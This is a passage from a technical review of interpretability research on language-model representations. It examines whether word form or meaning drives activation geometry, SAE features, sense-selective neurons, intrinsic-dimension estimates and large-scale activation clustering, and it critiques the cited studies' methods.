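| BERT | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

R exceeds the embedding value only at layer 0, and only in left-to-right models. The difference is 0.02–0.03 in most of these models and 0.10 in LLaMA-2-13B. R also exceeds the embedding value at layer 0 in two other Pythia models. At every later layer in the tables, R is below the embedding value. By the paper's criterion, there is therefore no evidence beyond layer 0 that the effect is more than inherited from the embeddings. The layers mostly weaken the advantage that form already has there.

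Even the rise at layer 0 is hard to interpret. Two occurrences of the same word form have identical embeddings, so their cosine is 1 whatever they mean. For embeddings, the ratio therefore becomes

R = (1 − synonym cosine) / (1 − unrelated-word cosine)

If these cosines are 0.5 and 0.3, R is (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.3) = 0.71. If a layer lowers both cosines by 0.2, R rises to 0.7/0.9 = 0.78. Any layer that pushes different vectors apart could have this effect, perhaps even one with random weights. Running the same test with trained embeddings and random layers would show whether training the layers matters.

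A ratio below the embedding value doesn't prove inheritance either, since the layers could erase the word's form and then recompute it. But the embedding stays in the residual stream unless something removes it, so inheritance is the simpler explanation. In either case, the finding that sharing a word produces more overlap than sharing a meaning still holds. The warning about superposition also still applies, because a neuron that responds to "bank" is responding to a word wherever that response comes from.

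### Removing twenty dimensions

Ait Hou and Hwa also tested whether the effect of form is confined to a few directions. For each of 62 words, they subtracted a synonym's average activation from the word's own. They ran a PCA on the 62 differences and removed the leading components from the activations. They then measured how much the overlap for same-word pairs with different meanings differed from the overlap for synonym pairs.

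Removing 20 dimensions shrank this gap from 0.119 to 0.047 in GPT-2 and from 0.097 to 0.033 in Pythia-1B. Removing 50 reversed it, so that synonyms overlapped more than different senses of the same word did. The 37–51% reduction that the paper reports for removing 20 dimensions is the fall in R, while the gap itself fell by 60–66%.

The effect of form may be less concentrated than it appears, even though 20 dimensions are less than 1% of the space. The 62 difference vectors can span at most 62 dimensions, so 20 is about a third of all the directions in which these words could differ on average from their synonyms, and 50 is about four fifths. The method therefore almost guarantees the reduction, at least for these 62 words.

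The paper probably also describes the change backwards. It reports that the removal made the two senses of a word slightly more alike and synonyms less alike, which would widen the gap. But the reported changes match the gaps in five of the six cases if both signs are reversed, so the removal probably made synonyms more alike, as one would expect.

### Features and neurons that ignore the sense

Some SAE features are about equally active for both senses of an ambiguous word such as "bank", even though SAEs are supposed to separate features that share neurons. Ait Hou and Hwa called a feature sense-blind if it was active for both senses and its average activity differed between them by less than half a standard deviation. Of the features active on the ambiguous words, 18–32% were sense-blind in GPT-2 and 19–36% in Pythia-410M. An SAE with four times as many features gave similar results.

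These percentages cover only features that are active on ambiguous words. A sense-blind feature also need not represent the word's form; it could mark nouns, for instance, or the start of a sentence. In the paper's main example, one GPT-2 feature was sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". The paper concludes that this feature encodes lexical form, but it was active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can hardly identify any particular word.

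Other evidence suggests that SAE features respond to meaning. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) compared the most active feature for a word in two contexts. When "space" referred to outer space, this feature promoted words such as "flight" and "gravity". When it meant a gap, a different feature promoted "occupied" and "vacated". In GPT-2, two senses of a word were also less similar in their SAE features than in their raw activations. That comparison is weak evidence, however, because sparse vectors can have low cosine similarity even when the meaning is the same.

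Minegishi and colleagues also counted how often words with different meanings had different top features. This became more common from about layer 6 onwards. However, an SAE with random activity scores almost perfectly on this measure, because its top features nearly always differ. Including pairs with the same meaning, which should share a top feature, makes the test more informative. At layer 4, features from attention outputs distinguished different meanings best, but they did worse than features from the residual stream or the MLP on a score that also included same-meaning pairs.

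Ait Hou and Hwa found a few neurons in the language models themselves that distinguish senses strongly. In GPT-2, fewer than 1% of neurons had activations that differed between two senses by more than two standard deviations. Some of these may have passed the threshold by chance, as about 1% of neurons would with only five sentences per sense. Almost none would with ten sentences, which is roughly the average number per sense.

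To see whether such neurons matter, they replaced the values of 142 neurons at a time with their averages, at the position of the ambiguous word. They then measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. These are the results for 53 words in GPT-2:

| Neurons replaced | Change on sentences with sense A | Change on sentences with sense B |
| --- | --- | --- |
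| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Replacing neurons selective for one sense of a word made the model worse at predicting sentences with that sense and barely affected its predictions for sentences with the other sense. The result is convincing for sense B but less so for sense A, because replacing random neurons changed the perplexity by a slightly larger amount in the opposite direction.

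Neurons that individually reveal little about a word's sense can still identify it together. On 20 ambiguous nouns from Wikipedia, a classifier using the GPT-2 neurons least selective for sense identified the sense with 84% accuracy, compared with 90% for the most selective quarter. Small differences in many neurons can add up, so the scarcity of selective neurons doesn't show that the network largely ignores meaning.

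### Senses within one word's cloud

Even if form determines roughly where a word's activations lie, meaning can arrange them within that region. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a given word through BERT and plotted the word's activations in two dimensions. The activations for "die" formed separate clusters for three meanings. Within one cluster, the sentences were arranged by roughly how many people had died.

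The plots came from UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbours together but can distort larger distances, so they don't show how far apart the senses are in the full space. In a numerical test, Coenen and colleagues averaged the activations for each labelled sense in SemCor and assigned new occurrences to the sense with the nearest average. This scored 71.1 out of 100, only modestly better than the 64.8 scored by always choosing the most common sense. The senses of most words are probably less neatly separated than those of "die".

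They also showed that a word can move towards the wrong sense when the text also uses it in that other sense. They took 25,096 pairs of sentences that used the same word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach", and joined each pair with "and". In BERT's last layer, the share of words that were closer to the average for the wrong sense rose from 2.4% to 8.2%. Adding a random sentence had no such effect, so longer text alone was not the cause. This may happen because the shared form leads the two occurrences to attend to each other, which would mix their meanings.

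In larger left-to-right models, the distances between uses of a word can follow meaning quite closely. Rivière and Trott used pairs such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", for which people had rated how related the two meanings were. Cosine distances in the best layer accounted for 15% of the variation in these ratings in the 14-million-parameter Pythia and 60% in the 6.9-billion-parameter version, close to the 64% that Rivière and Trott use as the human level. Both phrases in a pair contained the same word, so its form could not have produced the differences in distance.

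However, the separation between senses can shrink in the later layers. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) found that it peaked in the middle layers of three left-to-right models, GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. In Qwen2.5-32B, the median cosine distance between two senses was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle and 0.42 in the late layers. The next-word predictions for the two senses still moved further apart towards the output, so a smaller distance did not mean that the model had lost the distinction.

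These distances reflect more than meaning. When Scott and colleagues only moved a word such as "cat" from subject to object, its activations in the middle layers of Llama were 0.22 apart, compared with 0.55 for words used in two different senses. Some of their pairs also can't show any effect of meaning. "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" are identical up to and including "pen", so a left-to-right model must produce the same activation for "pen" in both.

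### When whole sentences share words

Rizwan and colleagues tested whether form outweighs meaning in whole sentences. They used triplets of an anchor sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares most of the anchor's words but means something else. In one triplet, the anchor is "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building" and the paraphrase is "The building contains the parked motorcycle". The distractor is the anchor with "inside" changed to "outside".

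They turned each sentence into a single vector, either by averaging the activations of all its tokens or by taking the activation of the last one. They then scaled the vectors to length 1 and measured the distances between them. If a is the anchor, p the paraphrase and x the distractor, the success rate at a layer is

SR = share of triplets where dist(a, p) < min(dist(a, x), dist(p, x))

The anchor and paraphrase must be the closest of the three pairs, which would happen a third of the time if the distances were in random order.

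One set of triplets came from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements, and the other from SugarCrepe++, a collection of image captions. The results depended on how the model had been trained:

| Type of model | CounterFact | SugarCrepe++ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained | Improves mainly in later layers | Many failures, even in later layers |
| Instruction-tuned | Like the pretrained model up to the middle, then improves faster | Many failures, even in later layers |
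| Trained for similarity | Almost perfect | Best when an object changes, poor when attributes or relations change |

Averaging the tokens generally worked better than using the last token. With averages, performance often dipped in the middle layers before recovering.

The near-perfect scores on CounterFact are not strong evidence that training for similarity removes the influence of form, because a model could pass by giving a lot of weight to names. For example, one anchor begins "Justin Fleming was originally from", its paraphrase also names Justin Fleming, and its distractor names Andrew Durante. Matching names doesn't help when SugarCrepe++ changes "open pizza boxes" to "closed pizza boxes", and models trained for similarity often failed on changes of this kind.

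Word form distorted the sentence comparisons most in roughly the middle half of the network, where Rizwan and colleagues' token probes also did worst. Sentence vectors from these layers also scored poorly on several tests of meaning, including retrieval and text similarity, although clustering and reranking scores did not dip there.

In the middle layers, both the word and the meaning of the sentence were hard to read. But probe performance partly recovered in later layers, and in a left-to-right model, earlier positions can't supply the current word unless it can be guessed from context. The middle activations must therefore still contain most of the information about the word, in a form the probes couldn't use.

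Form also affects tools built on activations. BERTScore scores a summary by comparing the activations of its tokens with those of another text. Rizwan and colleagues had a language model write false summaries of 500 news articles, reusing the articles' words but not their meaning. BERTScore scored the false summary at least as highly as the real one in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which uses the text's probability instead, did so in 20%.

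The researchers also edited 2,000 facts in Llama-3-8B and tested it on unrelated prompts. The model's top prediction changed for 57% of prompts worded like the edited facts and 49% of prompts worded differently. So shared wording can affect a model's output as well as the distances between its activations, although most of the disruption here did not depend on it.

### Why neurons, tokens and sentences can disagree

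Neuron overlap describes what one MLP computes, which is only one contribution to the residual stream. The MLP's second matrix determines how much each neuron contributes to the stream, so two similar neuron patterns can add quite different vectors if they differ in a few influential neurons. A ratio of 0.29 in GPT-2's last MLP is therefore not comparable to the share of an activation's variance that a word accounts for.

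Sentence vectors depend on how the tokens are combined. In a left-to-right model, the first four of the eight words, "A motorcycle is parked", have the same activations in the anchor and the distractor because the sentences have not yet diverged. The last three, "of a building", differ only to the extent that attention carries over the change from "inside" to "outside". If it carries over very little, the distance between the two averages (before scaling) is about an eighth of the distance between "inside" and "outside". The paraphrase uses other words in another order, so its average can easily be further from the anchor's than the distractor's is, and a model could therefore fail this test even if it distinguished "inside" from "outside" very clearly.

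This also explains how the senses of a word can be furthest apart in the middle layers even though sentence comparisons do badly there. Scott and colleagues compared two uses of one word, while Rizwan and colleagues needed the average over all the words to reflect the meaning of the sentence. The type of readout also matters. Rizwan and colleagues trained a linear probe to choose among the 1,000 most frequent senses in SemCor, and it also did worse in the middle layers of Gemma 3 12B. Two senses of "bank" can be far apart without lying along directions that a probe can use for hundreds of other words.

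## Can the choice of words create a geometric effect?

Researchers can hold the word fixed when they compare two senses of "bank", but usually not when they compare nouns with prepositions, because the two classes contain different words. English also has thousands of nouns but only a few dozen common prepositions, so a sample of prepositions repeats each word far more often than a sample of nouns of the same size. This repetition alone can change measurements of the geometry, such as estimates of intrinsic dimension.

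### Estimating dimension from neighbours

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a cloud of points varies. Points along a coiled wire have three coordinates but an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the distance along the wire is enough to locate each one.

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, needed only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂. If the points are evenly spread, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere within distance r₂. The volume of a d-dimensional ball grows as its radius to the power d, so the chance that the nearest neighbour is less than half as far away as the second is (½)ᵈ. That is 1 in 4 in two dimensions and about 1 in 1,000 in ten. In high dimensions, the two neighbours are therefore almost equally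 far away, and the estimate comes from how close their distances are:

estimated dimension = number of points / sum of ln(r₂/r₁)

If three points have ratios of 1.5, 1.2 and 2, the estimate is 3/(0.41 + 0.18 + 0.69), or about 2.3.

The answer can depend on how far from each point one looks. A spiral is one-dimensional at short range but two-dimensional at longer range, as *DADApy* (2022), a software library for such estimates, points out. Noise also matters. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, placed 5,000 points along a curve in three dimensions and added random noise. The two-neighbour method gave 2.99 instead of 1, because at very short range it saw only the noise. They therefore extended the method to more distant neighbours. A common choice is to compare the distance to the k-th neighbour with the distance to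 neighbour k/2. A ball that holds twice as many points has about twice the volume, so roughly

estimated dimension = ln 2 / ln(r_k / r_{k/2})

These estimates do not literally count the independent variables in a language model. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) points out that a finite vocabulary yields only finitely many texts of a given length, and a finite set of points has dimension 0. The paper also proves that the usual kinds of layers cannot raise the true dimension, yet the estimates for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B rose in the early layers.

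The estimated dimension rose because near and far neighbours moved away by similar amounts, which pushed the ratios of their distances towards 1. For instance, if two neighbours at distances 10 and 12 move to 20 and 22, the two-neighbour estimate from that point goes from 5.5 to 10.5. Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates closely followed a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over directions. An estimated dimension is therefore best read as a description of the distances between neighbours, so it is important to know which words those neighbours are.

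### Nouns and prepositions change places

*Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, by Osman, Baroni and Macocco, compares nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B. Each sample is a Wikipedia passage that ends at the target word, after at least three full sentences of context. With 10,000 samples per class and k = 128, nouns had a much higher estimated dimension in nearly every layer. This difference does not by itself show that nouns have a richer geometry because their meanings are more varied.

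Osman and colleagues then cut both classes to 25 word types with 400 tokens each. Prepositions now had the higher estimate across the layers.

Simple counting explains most of this. Suppose a sample has N tokens, divided equally among n word types. Each type has m = N/n tokens, so a token has at most m − 1 neighbours of its own type. If k is less than m, all k neighbours can be the same word. Once k reaches m, at least one must be a different word, and this happens at

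n = N/k

With N = 10,000 and k = 128, that is about 78 types. From about 156 types, even the 64th neighbour must be a different word, so both distances in the estimate then reach beyond the word's own tokens. The smallest possible share of neighbours from other words is 1 − (m − 1)/k, or 0 if that is negative:

| Sample | Word types | Tokens per type | Smallest share of the 128 neighbours from other words |
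| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All nouns | About 2,600 | About 4 | 98% |
| All prepositions | About 43 | About 230 | 0% |
| Either class after matching | 25 | 400 | 0% |

The original estimate for nouns therefore measured variation between different nouns, while the one for prepositions mostly measured how a single preposition's activations vary with context. (The 230 is an average, so a rare preposition may have fewer than 128 tokens, but most of the tokens belong to common prepositions.) After matching, both estimates could measure variation within a word, and prepositions varied in more directions. This fits Ethayarajh's finding that words such as "of" and "to" are among those whose representations change most between sentences.

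The matched result concerns variation within words, for 25 types per class, and the paper reports no matching on word length or on frequency in ordinary text. The result therefore doesn't show that prepositions are higher-dimensional in general.

### Crossing from one word to many

The researchers tested the counting rule with nouns alone. They built eleven samples of 10,000 tokens each, ranging from one noun repeated 10,000 times to 10,000 nouns used once each, and varied k from 16 to 512. The rule puts the crossing at 625 nouns for k = 16 and at about 20 for k = 512.

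The estimates changed where the rule predicted. When the researchers plotted them against k/m, the curves for all six values of k fell on nearly the same line, although the last layer was somewhat noisier. The crossing also appeared at the predicted point with another estimator, in seven other models, and in a sample that mixed nouns, verbs, adjectives and other word classes.

Below the crossing, samples with fewer nouns had higher estimates. Osman and colleagues suggest that having more tokens per noun shows more of the variation in that noun's activations. Above the crossing, samples with more nouns had higher estimates, but the increase levelled off. With k = 512, the estimates for 2,500 and 5,000 nouns were almost the same, because in both samples more than 99% of the neighbours had to be other words.

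The crossing itself is hard to interpret, as a made-up example shows. If there are 100 nouns with 100 tokens each, every token has only 99 others of the same noun. Its 64 nearest neighbours can all be that noun, but at k = 128 some must be other nouns.

| Position of the two neighbours | Distance to 64th | Distance to 128th | Estimated dimension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both among the word's own tokens | 10 | 10.5 | 14 |
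| One on each side of the gap | 10 | 14 | 2 |
| Both among other words | 14 | 14.4 | 25 |

The 2 in the middle row measures mainly the gap between words. In the real data, samples at the crossing had low estimates in early layers but were among the high ones by the final layers, perhaps because the gaps had closed. They also had a second, sharp peak in the later layers. Osman and colleagues attribute this peak to the crossing, though a researcher with only these samples might have taken it for a separate stage of processing. A broader peak in the middle layers appeared on both sides of the crossing, so it is less likely to come from the choice of sample.

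### How often neighbours are the same word

The rule determines when other words must enter a neighbourhood, but they can enter sooner. To measure how often they do, Osman and colleagues use the same-word fraction, which is the share of neighbours that are the same word. They counted only the nearest m − 1 neighbours, so the fraction would be 1 if every word formed a separate cloud.

In the most varied samples, the fraction of tokens whose nearest neighbour was of the same type fell from almost 1 to 0.2–0.4 by the last layers. With 5,000 nouns, only one of the other 9,999 tokens shares each token's type, so a fraction of 0.3 would mean that this one token was the nearest neighbour 30% of the time.

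Even in the last layers, a word's identity strongly affects which activations are nearest. But by then, most neighbours in the varied samples are activations of other words, even when k is small enough that they could all come from the same word. A researcher measuring variation within a word therefore can't rely on the counting rule alone in these layers.

### Part of speech without matched words

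Vallisa and colleagues recovered grammatical role from geometry, but they report no control for the number of word types in each class, or for the words' frequency or length. They estimated dimension within single documents of 1,000 to 1,500 words, in two masked-word models and two left-to-right models, and averaged the estimates by part of speech.

Their method adapts one from *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024). It counts a token's neighbours within one radius and then within a smaller one. In d dimensions, halving the radius should divide the count by about 2ᵈ, so a faster drop means a higher dimension. The neighbours can be any tokens in the document. In 1,200 words of English, "the" might occur 60 times and a typical noun once or twice. Many neighbours of "the" can therefore be other occurrences of "the", while nearly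 all neighbours of a noun are other words.

This matters for their classifier, which received no words, only dimension estimates and measures of how each token's neighbours changed across the layers. With data from all four models, it distinguished function words (determiners, pronouns and prepositions) from content words with 87.8% accuracy. Always answering "content word" would have scored about 63%, judging by the published precision and recall. When sorting tokens into seven parts of speech, the classifier was 53% accurate, compared with 17% when the features were shuffled.

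Geometry clearly predicts grammatical role in these documents, but that doesn't establish Vallisa and colleagues' conclusion that it encodes this role independently of lexical identity. The estimates partly depend on how often a word is repeated nearby, and function words are repeated much more than other words. Running the classifier on documents reduced to one token per word type would show how much of its success depends on repetition.

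The changes across layers are harder to attribute to word choice. "The" occurs equally often at every layer, so repetition alone can't make the estimate rise and fall. Repetition could still affect at which layers the estimate rises and falls if some words' activations spread out at earlier layers than others'.

Another of their results doesn't depend on neighbours. In the two masked-word models, they averaged the activations of the function words in each medical abstract and used the average to predict the abstract's specialty, such as oncology or cardiology. Accuracy rose sharply around layer 19 and came close to the accuracy from content words. Since they averaged the same words at every layer, the models must have made information about the topic easier to read from the activations of words like "the" and "of".

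Differences in the number of distinct words may also affect other comparisons. In *Linguistic Profiling of Transformer Embedding Geometry*, Domenichelli, Brunato and Dell'Orletta (2026) found that nouns, verbs and other open-class words had a higher dimension than short function words in BERT and GPT-2. Longer tokens also had a higher dimension than shorter ones. They interpreted this as evidence that richness of meaning shapes the space. But there are few very short words and they recur often, so a sample of long tokens will usually also contain more distinct words.

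*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) had already reported the number of types as a factor. The study sampled 50 tokens per part of speech from BERT and measured dimension by how easily a linear classifier can separate the classes. Classes with few types behaved much like single words, and their dimension grew from the first layer to the last. The more types a class had, the less its dimension tended to grow. Sampling equal numbers of tokens was therefore not enough to make the classes comparable.

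### Changing the structure but not the words

Sentence structure can affect estimated dimension even when the words stay the same. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, compared pairs such as these in six models:

- The politicians advised the potters that were waiting
- The potters that the politicians advised were waiting

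Both sentences contain the same eight words and end in "waiting", where the researchers took the activation. People find the second kind harder to process because a clause separates "potters" from its verb. This kind had the higher estimated dimension in the layers before the mid-network peak. After the peak, the difference disappeared, and in four models it reversed. Word choice cannot explain these differences because only the word order changed.

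In another test, the pairs differed only in whether "and" or "that" joined the clauses, as in "the tutor is writing and the banker is listening". The versions with "that", which nest each clause inside the one before, had clearly higher estimates from around the peak onwards. This effect could come partly from the word "that" itself.

In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) generated 17-word sentences with 12 variable positions, each filled from its own list of 50 words. In one version, they chose every word independently. In others, they chose words in fixed groups of two, three or four, which reduced the number of independent choices from 12 to 6, 4 or 3. Grouping the words didn't change how common each one was overall. In trained models, the estimated dimension of the activations reflected the number of independent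 choices, so word frequencies alone don't determine it.

### Word length can hide an analogy

The choice of words can also hide a pattern. If a model has a consistent direction for "capital of", the step from "Austria" to "Vienna" should be parallel to the step from "Switzerland" to "Bern". In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in the layer 0 activations of Gemma-2-2B and found that most of the steps were far from parallel.

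In a principal component analysis of the differences between paired words, the first component mainly tracked the difference in length between the words' last tokens. This model is trained, so the effect has a different source from the clustering by length in the frozen picture embeddings.

To see how length gets in the way, suppose that activations have two dimensions, one for the number of letters and one for being a capital:

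| Step | Change in letters | Change in "capital" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Austria to Vienna | −1 | 2 |
| Switzerland to Bern | −7 | 2 |

The cosine between the two steps is 0.68. Without the first dimension, they are identical.

Li and colleagues removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions along which groups differ a lot from one another but vary little internally. Here the groups were relations, such as country to capital. Afterwards, the steps formed much tighter clusters and the analogies were much closer to parallel.

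However, the method used the relations to find the distracting directions, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. It also suppresses anything that varies within a relation, not just length, and some of the directions had no clear interpretation. The study therefore shows that length was a large source of variation in that layer, but not that removing length alone would reveal the analogies. A stricter test would find the directions using some relations and check whether suppressing them also helps with others.

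### Frequency in the sample and in the language

Word frequency could mean how often a word occurs in the sample or how often it occurs in the language. Osman and colleagues show that frequency in the sample strongly affects estimated dimension, because it determines how many neighbours can be the same word. They didn't isolate the effect of frequency in the language. Their matched sample contained 400 tokens of each word, but the model had seen "of" far more often in training than any noun, which could explain some of the remaining difference between prepositions and nouns. Comparing common nouns with rare nouns, at 400 tokens each, would show whether frequency in the language has an effect of its own.

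### Matching the samples

A fair comparison starts with equal numbers of types in each class and equal numbers of tokens per type. The right number of tokens depends on the question. With 25 types and k = 128, for example, two designs measure different things:

| Question | Tokens per type | Neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How does each word vary with context? | 400 | All 128 can be the same word |
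| How are different words spread out? | 40 | The 64th and 128th must be other words |

Calculating the same-word fraction for each class at every layer is also useful. If the fraction falls at an earlier layer for nouns than for prepositions, the two estimates no longer measure the same thing at that layer, even though the samples match.

Researchers can control for frequency and length by pairing each preposition with a similar noun. "Between" could be paired with a seven-letter noun that is about as common in a large corpus. Since Li and colleagues found an effect of the last token's length, it would help to use only words that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. Some words, such as "of", will have no match because no noun is nearly as common. A matched comparison has to leave them out, so its result applies only to less common prepositions.

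The choice of 25 nouns could also matter. Osman and colleagues repeated each of their noun experiments four times and got almost the same estimates, but they used the same nouns each time and changed only the passages. Drawing new sets of nouns would show how much the result depends on the particular ones chosen.

The most closely matched comparison uses words that belong to both classes, as *Everyone Was Right* did with nouns and verbs. For example, "inside" is a noun in "the inside of the box" and a preposition in "inside the box". Few words like this exist, but a difference between their two uses can't come from spelling or length.

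## What does clustering find in large, varied text?

Researchers who cluster activations from ordinary text usually use whatever words the documents contain, so a few very common words supply a large share of the activations. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) reduced this imbalance before clustering, which makes it a useful starting point even though BERT is now old.

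### A thousand clusters in BERT

They started with 250,000 sentences of news, about 5 million tokens. They dropped closed-class words and words that occurred only once or more than ten times, which left about 210,000 tokens. They then used hierarchical clustering to divide each layer's activations into 1,000 clusters, averaging 210 tokens each. Because each remaining word occurred at most ten times, a cluster of average size must have contained at least 21 different words.

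Three annotators read 279 clusters from the last layer, along with the original sentences, and judged 243 (87%) meaningful. Of their 174 labels, 152 concerned meaning. Many clusters needed more than one label. The words in one cluster were all superlatives ending in "-est", so both form and grammar described it. Two neighbouring clusters contained decimal numbers, one from percentages and the other from sums of money. A number such as "9.6" can appear in either, so context must have separated them.

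The 87% is hard to interpret because the annotators accepted any lexical, grammatical or semantic relation they could find, and they did not rate random groups of words or clusters from an untrained BERT for comparison.

Dalvi and colleagues used automatic labels to compare layers. Clusters of words that share a sequence of letters were most common at the embedding layer and became rarer with depth. When BERT split a word into pieces, the researchers averaged the pieces' vectors, so two words with a piece in common already shared part of their vector before the first layer. Clusters that matched a part of speech were more common in the middle and upper layers. In the last layer, 30% of clusters matched a part of speech and 23% matched a pattern of capital letters.

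### From 200,000 tokens to 25 million

Hierarchical clustering can't handle much more text than this because it compares every pair of tokens. With 200,000 tokens there are 20 billion pairs, and storing one distance for each takes 160 GB at eight bytes per number. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) measured 229 GB of memory use at that size, and hierarchical clustering failed on larger samples. For 25 million tokens, the distances alone would take about 2.5 million GB. K-means compares each token only with the k centroids. It needed 17.5 GB and about seven minutes for 500,000 tokens, whereas hierarchical clustering took 3.5 hours for 100,000.

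K-means does not seem to produce worse clusters. In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) ran both methods on the same tokens, using BERT models fine-tuned to label words. They counted a cluster as aligned if at least 95% of its words belonged to one human-defined category, and a category as found if some cluster aligned with it.

| Type of category | Aligned clusters, hierarchical | Aligned clusters, k-means | Categories found, hierarchical | Categories found, k-means |
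| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech | 48% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Detailed grammatical role | 67% | 71% | 23% | 24% |
| Semantic class | 47% | 59% | 51% | 60% |

Training BERT on these labels pushes its activations towards the categories. The comparison therefore shows which method better recovers groups that the training encouraged, but it is weak evidence about the groups in an ordinary BERT. Hawasly and colleagues also applied k-means to Llama-2, and k-means found more parts of speech when they used more text.

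The 2026 study modelled on Elman's experiment applied k-means to a much larger sample. It drew 50,000 documents from the Pile, a collection that includes web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. The study dropped documents shorter than 512 tokens, cut the rest to that length and ran them through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recorded the residual stream after layer 20 of 28 at every position except the first, which gave nearly 25 million activations. It then subtracted the mean from each activation and scaled the result to length 1.

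K-means divided a random sample of one million of these activations into 64 clusters. Five rounds of splitting every cluster in two then produced 2,048 clusters, with an average of about 490 training activations each. Each of the 25 million activations was then assigned to the cluster with the nearest centroid. The splits form a tree, as in Elman's analysis, but this tree is built from the top down, which avoids comparing all pairs of activations.

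### Nouns, drug codes and three kinds of "in"

The author labelled clusters by reading examples from them. The 64 top-level clusters included clusters of adjectives, verbs, nouns, place names, biomedical terms and drug codes. The noun cluster first split into physical things and social or abstract ones. The next split divided the physical nouns into objects and spaces, and the others into concepts and groups. Elman's nouns had also divided by meaning.

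Several clusters under one top-level cluster contained the word "in". One had it after a verb, another in medical contexts, and a third at the start of a sentence. The first two normally involve the same vocabulary item, so the embedding can't have separated them, and the difference must come from the preceding words. The third cluster could be lexical, because the word is normally written "In" at the start of a sentence, and "In" has its own embedding.

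Other splits made no sense. The verb cluster, for instance, divided into two groups that both contained "is", "was", "are" and "be". Some splits also produced a cluster of just one word. K-means always returns two groups when set to find two, so splits like these are expected. The study didn't estimate what share of the splits were meaningful or repeat the clustering with another starting point or sample.

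The author also searched for sequences of clusters, such as a token from the "was/were" cluster, then one from a cluster of verbs about inaugurating things, then one from an "in" cluster. This search returned sensible phrases, as did the other five combinations of two verb clusters and three prepositions. However, searching for the same words in the same order would also return sensible phrases, because the documents are mostly grammatical. The result shows that the clusters contain consistent kinds of word, but it provides little evidence about the network.

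### Telling a cluster from a random mixture

To measure coherence, the study gave another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two sets of 20 excerpts with one token marked in each excerpt. One set came from a single cluster, and the other had one excerpt from each of 20 different clusters. Over 500 trials, Gemini identified the single-cluster set about 97% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the sets came from SAE features instead, it was right about 79% of the time. Accuracy on clusters was already nearly perfect with 64 clusters and rose only slightly with 2,048.

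The gap is too large to be chance, but it may partly come from how the study picked the excerpts. It represented each cluster by the 20 examples closest to the centroid, and each SAE feature by the 20 examples on which it was most active. The author suggests that this favoured the clusters, since the top 20 were a tiny part of a cluster but about half of the examples available for an SAE feature. The same calculation can be done for the 2,048 clusters:

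| | Activations searched | Groups | Activations per group | Top 20 as a share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-level clusters | 10.32 million | 64 | 161,000 | 0.01% |
| Final clusters | 10.32 million | 2,048 | 5,000 | 0.4% |
| SAE features | 2.55 million | 65,536 | 39 | 51% |

The last row underestimates the number of examples per SAE feature. Dividing the activations by the number of groups is correct for clusters, because each activation belongs to exactly one. But an SAE normally has many features active on each token. If 50 were active on each token, the average feature would be active on 39 × 50 = 1,950 tokens, and the top 20 would be about 1% of them. Some rare features would still have few examples, but "half" is probably far too high for most features.

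Going from 64 to 2,048 clusters also made the pool of examples 32 times smaller, but the judge's accuracy did not fall. Narrower clusters may have made up for the smaller pool. Even so, the difference in selection probably explains less of the gap than the author suggests.

The marked token is a bigger problem. If a cluster contains only the word "in", the judge sees 20 marked "in"s in one set and a mixture of words in the other, so it can choose correctly without reading the context. Grouping all occurrences of each word, without using the network, would therefore score close to 100%. An SAE feature that responds to a medical topic across many different words would be harder to recognise, even though it might reveal more about what the network had computed. The clusters may have beaten the SAE partly because they were more lexical.

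The study has no baseline that groups tokens by word, so it can't show how much the activations add beyond the word itself. It also has no decoys with the same token as the cluster. For the cluster of "in" after verbs, these would be 20 occurrences of "in" from other clusters, and the judge could succeed only by noticing the context. The study also didn't cluster activations from a model with random weights, although Heap and colleagues had shown that features of random transformers can be easy to explain.

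### Replacing an activation with a centroid

The study also tested whether clusters affect what the model writes. It replaced the activation at a prompt's last token, after layer 20, with a vector pointing in the direction of a cluster's centroid, at the same distance from the overall mean as the original activation. The model then continued the text.

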